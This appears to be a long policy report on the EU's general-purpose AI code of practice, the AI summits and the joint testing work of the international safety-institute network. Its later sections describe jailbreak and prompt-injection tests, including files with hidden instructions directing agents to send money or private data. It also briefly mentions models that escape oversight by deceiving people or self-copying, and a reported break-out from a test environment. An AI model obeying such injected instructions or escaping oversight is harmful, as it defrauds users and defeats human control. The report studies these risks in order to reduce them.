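Amending the AI Act is slow, so legislators left much of the detail about general-purpose models to a code of practice, which can change without a vote in Parliament. Independent experts wrote the first code in just over nine months, while developers and hundreds of other participants commented on their drafts. They finished ten weeks late, and about three weeks after that 26 companies had signed, including most of the leading American developers.

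### A duty in the law, a method in the code

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests they should run or how often. If legislators had specified this in 2023, they would have had to guess, and better methods would soon have made some of their choices obsolete. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company instead writes a framework that describes how it will test its models, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as the models become more dangerous. It then reports to the AI Office on what it has done.

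Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, although the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that following it would not be "conclusive evidence". Companies that refuse to sign have to satisfy the Commission another way. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, points out that the Commission also considers a company's commitments under a code when it sets fines. If the AI Office had found the code inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Developers therefore had good reason to help produce a code they could accept.

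### Nine months of drafting

Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, based on their expertise and independence. They included Bengio and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only AI researcher Hogarth found in his British department in June 2023. The 13 led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and how companies manage risk internally.

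So the companies advised on the code but did not write it. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which gave them a better chance than most participants to argue their case. The chairs also received written comments from all sides: 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs did not need everyone to agree, whereas the bodies that write European standards work by consensus. This difference may help to explain why the code was ready for the model rules while the standards for high-risk systems were not.

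| Version | Published | Time since the previous step | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 6 weeks | Required, with the AI Office as a possible tester |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 5 weeks | Required, with an exemption for models similar to existing ones |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 12 weeks | Required from November 2025, with more detailed exemptions |
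| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 17 weeks | Required, with two exemptions |

The early rounds left the chairs little time to consider feedback. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they explained that they had concentrated on clarifying the text because they had received the feedback so recently, and promised to discuss many of the proposals more carefully before the third draft. They had planned to publish that draft in the week of 17 February, but took about three weeks longer to deal with the comments and make the text legally sound. Participants then had until 30 March to respond. That left the chairs 33 days to finish the code by the legal due date of 2 May, but they took 102 days.

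The final code came out 69 days late. Companies then had 23 days to study it before their duties began to apply, which was very little time for any that had to change how they tested their models. The delay probably did little harm, though, because developers had been reading drafts since November and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026.

### What changed between the drafts

Whether outsiders must test a model before its release was still "fiercely contested" in March 2025, according to interface (2025), a think tank that supported mandatory tests. The first draft would have had signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or other evaluators, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

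The second draft also expected companies to give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models already in use. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that this went far beyond existing practice. It suggested alternatives such as bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

The chairs listed their responses in the European Commission's third draft. After releasing a model, companies could give researchers access through an ordinary API. The requirement to use outside assessors before release would not start until November 2025, because many participants had complained that there were too few competent ones. Companies could also reject assessors who would not protect their trade secrets.

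Industry wanted more, and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a second paper in the same register, asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional, arguing that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external tests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used another paper in the register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), to lobby for mandatory tests by qualified independent bodies.

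The chairs kept the requirement. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final code exempts a model that is about as safe as an existing one and a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. If qualified evaluators stay scarce, the second exemption could release many companies from the requirement.

Companies got more of what they wanted on paperwork. The second draft expected them to assess every six months whether they were following their frameworks and whether the frameworks were still adequate. The industry paper said this would divert safety researchers into producing redundant documents. In the third draft, the chairs dropped the assessment of whether companies were following their frameworks and made the assessment of adequacy yearly, or sooner after an important change. They also removed all the numerical performance indicators. The paper had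 complained about an expectation that companies would commit a fixed percentage of their engineering hours.

Civil society groups were more concerned about which risks companies had to assess. The digital rights group CDT complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the main list no longer included discrimination or harm to privacy. Seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", as reported in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Ada Lovelace Institute also thought the chairs had "considerably diluted" the safeguards since the first draft, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from outside assessment. But twelve digital industry associations found the same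 draft too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

Opinions of the process were just as mixed. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the chairs' openness. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that the drafting had no structured rules, even though the code would in practice shape how the Commission enforced the law. That informality probably helped the chairs work quickly, but it also makes it harder to trace who was responsible for a change. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

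### Who signed and what it meant

The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Kroet reported. Anthropic and Mistral also signed, although Mistral's chief executive had joined the campaign to suspend the rules only weeks before. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so xAI must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

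*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 28 full signatories by April 2026 and 21 by September, because eight small organisations had dropped off and one had joined. All the large developers that had signed stayed. Meta was still not on the list, and neither were the main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies have published some of the most widely used open-weight models.

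In its first year, the code gave signatories a promise of easier compliance more than legal protection. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offered them "streamlined compliance" while the AI Office could talk to companies but not yet fine them. One speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* thought companies that refused to sign were making themselves targets, because the Commission could start building a case against them straight away and open an investigation once its enforcement powers began.

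Refusing to sign the code may not have saved companies much work either. Mätzler infers from the August 2026 requests for information that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. If that is right, the office now uses the voluntary code as the standard for all providers.

### What is known about compliance

Outsiders still know very little about whether signatories keep their commitments. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices match the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), but this is the company's own account. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced whether any signatory had kept or broken the code. In its August requests, the Commission asked developers how much access they gave to outside evaluators, so it was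 still collecting evidence on the provision that participants had argued over most.

The break-outs of July 2026 also raised doubts about signatories' commitment to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. If Benifei was right that the EU learned of OpenAI's incident from a blog post, the company either did not think the commitment covered a break-out during a test, or reported the incident too late. The industry paper on the third draft had included a request that the chairs drop the reporting of "near-misses" because their scope was unclear.

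The Act left the details to the code, but companies that want to comply may also struggle to interpret the code. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to read the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It includes a detailed checklist for the measure it identifies as most in need of clarification.

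The AI Office also needs people to check what companies tell it. In July 2025 the chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit as the UK institute does, with its own headhunters, higher pay and much faster hiring. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff a year later. Virkkunen put the safety unit at over 40, still less than half of what the chairs had wanted.

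### The second code

The EU used the same approach for its next code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The Commission started work on 5 November 2025 and planned to finish in May or June 2026. It published the final version on 10 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). That was 53 days before the duties applied.

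| | General-purpose models | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 13 | 6 |
| Opening meeting to final code | 283 days | 217 days |
| Finished on schedule | No, 69 days late | Yes |
| Time left before duties applied | 23 days | 53 days |
| First signatories | 26 | More than 180 |

The second code took 66 fewer days. Experience may have helped, since the AI Office already had a procedure and knew how long each round was likely to take. But the subject was also much narrower. CEPIS's *European Commission Publishes Final AI Content Labelling Code of Practice* gives the number of experts as six. They had to work out how to mark a synthetic image or label a deepfake, but not how a company should test for the loss of control over a model. Two codes are too few to separate the effect of experience from that of an easier task.

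The larger number of signatories reported in August doesn't show that the second code was more popular, because more kinds of organisation could sign it. It was open to organisations that only use AI to produce content, whereas the first was only for companies that provide general-purpose models.

### Is a code faster than a law?

Whether drafting with industry saves time depends on the starting date used. The first code took nine months from its opening meeting, 19 months from the draft rules for AI models of November 2023, and about 50 months from the Commission's original proposal. The EU turned those draft rules into law in eight months, slightly less time than it took to write the code explaining them. But legislators already had a bill under negotiation, and they could be brief because they left the hard questions to the code.

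The code still saved time because the chairs wrote it during the waiting period the Act already allowed. The duties began on the planned date even though the code was late. If legislators had tried to settle the same details in the Act, they would probably have delayed the whole law or written something much vaguer.

It is less clear that working with industry sped up the drafting. The chairs delayed the third draft partly to deal with comments, and the last round took three times as long as scheduled. The companies' involvement seems instead to have made them quicker to accept the code. By the time the chairs finished, they knew what most developers would tolerate, and the signatures followed within weeks. A code written without the companies might have been ready in May but had far fewer signatories, and the AI Office would then have had to examine many more companies' alternative methods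 one at a time.

The main advantage of a code should come when it needs revising, because the new version doesn't have to wait for an enabling law. The chairs recommended a lighter review about every two years, along with emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. But companies would have to sign any new version, and they could refuse if they disliked the changes. A full redraft at the pace of the first two codes would take seven to nine months, about as long as the Omnibus took to amend the Act.

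The EU has yet to show that it can do better. In September 2026 the Commission's website still offered the July 2025 version of the code. Its drafters had named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models, but by September 2026 each developer had released more capable ones.

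## How fast can states agree? The AI summits

Governments have agreed on joint declarations about AI much faster than the years MacAskill and Moorhouse expect treaties to take. Britain announced the first AI Safety Summit on 7 June 2023 (UK government, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*) and opened it at Bletchley Park 21 weeks later. On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

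*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that the summits' main products have all been voluntary. The series is therefore better judged by what governments and companies did after signing than by the signatures themselves.

| Summit | Preparation | Who signed the declaration | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 21 weeks | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
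| Seoul, May 2024 | Under 7 months | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 15 months | 58 countries, by the first count | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 12 months | 88 countries and international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They planned to meet again in 2024 but set no other dates.

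The list of signatories was broad for such a new subject, and included Israel, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Kenya, though not Russia. But governments could sign without changing any of their own rules.

A smaller group made a more demanding agreement on the second day. Ten countries and the EU joined leading developers in backing a plan for governments to help test new models before release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China did not take part.

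Participants also raised bolder ideas. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Some suggested that governments might presume certain models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, or start testing models while companies were still training them. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists these among the policies to discuss again at the summits in Korea and France. The declarations that governments signed at Seoul included neither the presumption of danger nor testing during training.

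A year after Bletchley, the British and American institutes had jointly tested an unreleased model, and an international team had published an interim report on the science of AI safety. The report came directly from the summit, where governments had agreed to support it. The summit had less to do with the testing, because the UK Taskforce had begun preparing for it months before Bletchley.

### Seoul

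The next two summits already had hosts when Bletchley opened. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next full one in a year. By that timetable, Seoul was about three weeks late and Paris about three months late, which are modest delays for international diplomacy.

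Leaders from the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. They also said they aimed to link their safety institutes, which later led to the Network. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Mexico and New Zealand joined the signatories, while Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign. China did not rule out taking part again, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

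The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories. In the texts that the Australian government collected as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they described two severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe.

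This was the closest the summits came to a common limit on AI, but the ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. A government could take part in good faith without agreeing to anything by then.

### What the companies did with their promise

Companies made firmer promises at Seoul than governments did. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Samsung, and four more joined later. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Two of the later four, MiniMax and 01.AI, are also Chinese.

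Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which it would consider those risks intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pledge. Companies had just under nine months to publish a safety framework setting this out before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such frameworks before Seoul, so the other signatories had examples to copy.

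By the deadline, six of the original sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, takes these figures from the Seoul Commitment Tracker, run by a watchdog group called the Midas Project. The group also graded what companies had written. Anthropic got the highest mark, a B-, and six companies got an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

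Grades depend on the grader's opinion, so a count of published frameworks is a useful check. METR (formerly ARC Evals, one of the UK Taskforce's outside partners) counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In November, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also counted at least twelve, and found that companies had announced more than half of them that year. The two counts suggest that at least seven appeared in the first three months of 2025, close to the deadline. Its public date seems to have hurried companies that might otherwise have waited.

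After that, progress stopped. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still has frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. IBM has summarised its existing practices and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but neither has produced what it promised. The other six, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, have published no framework.

The published frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), outsiders often can't compare or audit the companies' thresholds. A company can therefore release a model on its own schedule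 and still claim to be about as careful as its rivals.

Safety frameworks have done better as an idea than the voluntary commitment did, because legislators took them up. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require them from some developers. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline but agreed to write a framework when it signed the EU's code of practice five months later. By the time the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for AI models, companies and their critics had spent two years learning what a framework should contain.

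### Why a report moved faster than a rule

Governments got a more complete result from the scientific report. On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, they agreed to support it, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. His team had an interim version ready for the Seoul summit, less than seven months later, and published the full report in January 2025, about 15 months after being commissioned. The team published a second report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in February 2026.

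The mandate explains much of this speed. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the team would only summarise existing research on frontier AI and would make no policy recommendations. The UK provided the secretariat, so the writers didn't have to wait for thirty governments to agree on a budget or a headquarters.

Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, was an inspiration. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which can take days of negotiation. The Bletchley mandate gave national representatives an advisory role instead. Scientists who disagreed could also set out both views, an option legislators don't have because they must eventually choose one rule.

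A rule also needs much more supporting work than a report, as the EU's postponed high-risk rules showed. A report is easy to finish because nobody has to do anything when it comes out, but its effect depends entirely on who reads it and whether they act.

The team did benefit from one delay, to the Paris summit, which France had first planned for November 2024. The team had to publish before the summit, and the full report came out a couple of weeks ahead of it. Under the original schedule, the team would have had to finish at least two months sooner or arrive with the interim version again.

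Even a yearly report proved too slow for the subject, so the team began publishing shorter updates between full editions and had issued two by November 2025. The change was easy because governments didn't have to negotiate anything.

The United Nations took longer to set up a comparable body. In September 2024 its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly took another 11 months to settle the terms, and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel therefore could not meet until almost 17 months after the Compact, by which time Bengio's team had published its second full report. The Assembly had scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a publication by the panel dated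 1 July. The slower process gave the UN a mandate from almost every country, including the many that Britain had not invited to Bletchley.

### From safety to opportunity

The agenda began to widen before Paris. At Seoul, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and ministers spent as much of their statement on small businesses, energy use and education as on severe risks.

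France went much further with its AI Action Summit, which President Macron used to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The summit's declaration called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. By the end of the summit, 58 countries had signed it, including China and India, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom had not signed it.

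Their objections were almost opposite, and France probably could not have satisfied both governments with one document. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, though Washington did not immediately explain its refusal to sign. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported that a British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

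Governments had also hoped to consider proposals on severe risks in Paris. According to TVC News, governments and companies had expected the summit to define thresholds that would require an international response, but it "went the other way". Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". In July 2026, 17 months later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still described thresholds that each company had set for itself.

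India had a year to prepare the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and chose access to AI and its uses in development as the main themes. The declaration had 88 signatories, this time including the United States, Britain and China. It relied on voluntary initiatives, such as sharing tools and examples of good practice. Leading developers made new commitments to share data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages. These commitments could be useful, particularly in countries where models work badly in the local language, but unlike the Seoul commitments, they don't include a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

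It is too early to apply the same one-year test to the New Delhi summit, whose first anniversary is in February 2027. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Loss of purpose or the price of wider membership

Critics think the summits abandoned the purpose for which Britain started them. *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, an opinion piece in India's Deccan Herald, contrasted the specific commitments on testing that companies made at the first two summits with the "hazy goals" of Paris. The writer complained that the United States would not accept even those. On this view, the summits kept their participants by dropping the subject on which governments most needed to agree.

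The more favourable judgement starts from the countries missing at Bletchley. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, saw Paris as an opportunity to change a discussion whose terms Britain had set with strong American support, although he thought France first had to define its alternative more clearly. Most countries do not build frontier models, and their governments may care more about whether their citizens can afford AI, whether it works in their languages and how it will affect jobs. A summit that discusses only catastrophic risk gives them little reason to come, and they may later resist rules they had no part in writing.

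Wider membership probably explains some of the change, but the countries at Bletchley already had most of the disagreements that supposedly made a text about catastrophic harm impossible later. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all attended and endorsed such a text.

Changes of host and government seem at least as important. France and India each wanted to attract investment and shape AI's benefits. Under President Biden, the United States had helped Britain put risk on the agenda, but by the Paris summit it had a president who saw regulation as a threat to American companies. The same administration refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi a year later, which suggests that the later text was easier to accept.

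More preparation time did not lead to stronger promises either. Britain had five months to prepare for Bletchley and France had fifteen for its summit, yet the French summit produced the vaguer agreement on safety. This suggests that the limit was more likely how much governments were willing to promise than how long they had to prepare, and nothing in the summit process obliged them to promise more each year.

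### The Paris Call

In late 2026 France tried again with a smaller group. At the G7 summit in June, Macron had urged wealthy democracies to cooperate on regulating advanced AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for an international forum to draw up guardrails (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). Less than five months later, on 9 November, about 50 people joined talks in Paris and online. *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists his priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

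Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the resulting Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies, which promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. The Call brought safety back to the centre of a joint declaration, but the United States and China, the two governments that matter most to frontier AI, did not sign. Neither did Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Call lacked teeth. The Call commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so nobody will be able to show that a signatory is late.

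## From declaration to joint testing: the international network

Governments kept one of their Seoul promises within six months. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on 21 May, declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network. The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, after three of its members had tested a model together. Members have since completed two larger exercises and written guidance for people who test AI. They have developed shared methods, but they can't use the Network to inspect a company or to hold one another to an agreement.

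### Ten members and no fixed duties

The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is a member although it had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but did not become members in their own right.

Before the launch, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the statement left open what the institutes would do together. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) settled on four kinds of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and helping other countries take part. Members only "plan to" do these things, and each plan applies only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The mission statement doesn't oblige anyone to contribute money, staff or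 a minimum number of tests.

Members therefore contribute what they have and are willing to give. Singapore's institute ran most of the multilingual tests and the UK institute led the work on cybersecurity. Other members supplied people who could judge a model's answers in languages such as Farsi, which Canada's institute covered.

At the launch, governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. That total seems to include only the first of four annual payments from South Korea. The money was for research, so the Network still had no budget of its own.

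### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly released model Llama 3.1 405B to find out whether three teams would get the same result from the same test. They knew that some of the tests were too easy for them to learn much about the model itself.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in the Singaporean. The teams exchanged code and logs and found two causes for the differences. Their software picked out the model's final answer in different ways, and they had allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

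A reading comprehension test produced a wider gap because the American team had chosen to put more work into its instructions and to ask the model to reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. If an international agreement had set a limit of 80 on this test, the model would have exceeded it in the American test and stayed under it in the other two.

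The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had given it worked examples only in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help with later tests.

### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages. They published their first results on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part.

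*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. Singapore's institute gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime or non-violent crime, or tried to jailbreak the model. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups. Another AI model and human annotators both graded the answers.

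Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Jailbreaks were the main weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled them acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, the best non-English result was about 8 percent better than the English one for one model and 14 percent better for the other.

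The AI grader was less reliable than the institutes wanted. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones, and on more than 5 percent in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the grader approved an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. For example, one user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this because of the warning, but the annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

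The institutes based these results on a single run in each language, with few annotators for most languages. Literal translation was also a problem, since an English name in the middle of a Telugu prompt can cause model errors unrelated to safety. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, which takes far more work than translating them.

### Testing agents

The members published the third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The same nine members took part as in the second exercise, without the United States.

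Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file readers. Some tasks were plainly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send someone money or private data. A third group tested whether the agent noticed a risk by itself, such as when a user asked it to post several tweets and one contained a password.

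The larger model, whose weights were not public, passed 46 percent of the time on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23 percent of the time. These rates were far lower than in the second exercise, although the models and tasks were different. The rates also reflect both safety and skill, because an agent could fail some tasks only because it could not use a tool.

Poor skills could also make a model look safe. The smaller model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian testers suspected that it was just worse at following them in Farsi. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

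Grading was also harder. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Human annotators also disagreed with each other about whether to force a verdict on doubtful cases or mark them as impossible to assess. They had to discuss questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

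The UK led the second half, in which the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 119 hacking puzzles. They ran the same baseline first, then each changed different settings to see which affected the score. Most settings had little effect. For example, doubling the amount of text an agent could use barely increased the number of puzzles it solved.

Faults in the tests may have mattered more. On one set of puzzles, the testers found signs of a technical fault in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A tester who missed such errors could underestimate a model's hacking ability.

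In the report's analysis, Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, but the summary mistakenly names Model F.

Seah and colleagues called this the Network's largest exercise so far, and the members' accounts of their 2026 meetings do not mention a fourth exercise. None of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The American and British institutes had tested one in October 2024, but as a pair rather than through the Network, and each had its own agreement with the developer.

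### A new name and a first guide

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the Network, dropping the word "safety". Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that the change reflected a "re-focus" of the Network's priorities. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their names that year. The UK became coordinator, which involves helping to shape the scientific work, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

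The new name describes the joint exercises quite well, since they had always been mainly about method. But in the founding mission statement, the members had also promised a common understanding of AI's risks. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles the members had agreed on by February 2026, such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty. The members had not agreed whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm.

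They published their first guide when they met in Seoul in July 2026, 20 months after the launch. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises third-party evaluators, who assess models for businesses and governments, to record the model version, settings and prompts. Such records would have helped the three teams of 2024 find the cause of their differences sooner. The guide also advises evaluators to set aside some questions, typically 20 to 30 percent, and not look at them until the final run, so that they don't adjust their methods to suit the answers.

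The guide covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out how to interpret the results, which the mission statement had listed as a subject for shared work. It also leaves out agents and attempts to break a model's safeguards, a large omission given that OpenAI disclosed in the same month that its models had broken out of a test environment. The members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

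American participation has varied more than that of any other leading member.

| Stage | Months from the Seoul statement | American part |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and first exercise, November 2024 | 6 | Host, first chair and one of three testers |
| Second exercise, February 2025 | 9 | Not a listed participant |
| Third exercise, July 2025 | 14 | Not a listed participant, but attended the Vancouver meeting |
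| Renaming, December 2025 | 18 | Host |
| First guide, July 2026 | 26 | Still a member; the guide builds on an American draft |

The United States no longer appeared among the testers after the change of administration, but it kept much of its influence over methods. The hacking tests of July 2025 still used code from the American institute. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said American participation aimed to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

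### What a joint inspectorate would need

The Network's documents grant no right to inspect a company or examine a model. Members can share their own test results, but each decides what is "appropriate" to share, and no published rule protects confidential information once a member has passed it on. The Network also cannot bind its members. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute, although the US was a founding member of the Network and the UK institute was its coordinator.

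| What an inspectorate needs | What the Network has | Would money or time alone close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests for agents and dangerous abilities | A guide to simpler tests | Largely |
| Permanent staff and secure computers | Staff lent by members | Yes |
| Inspectors whom all sides trust | Officials who answer to their own governments | Only in part |
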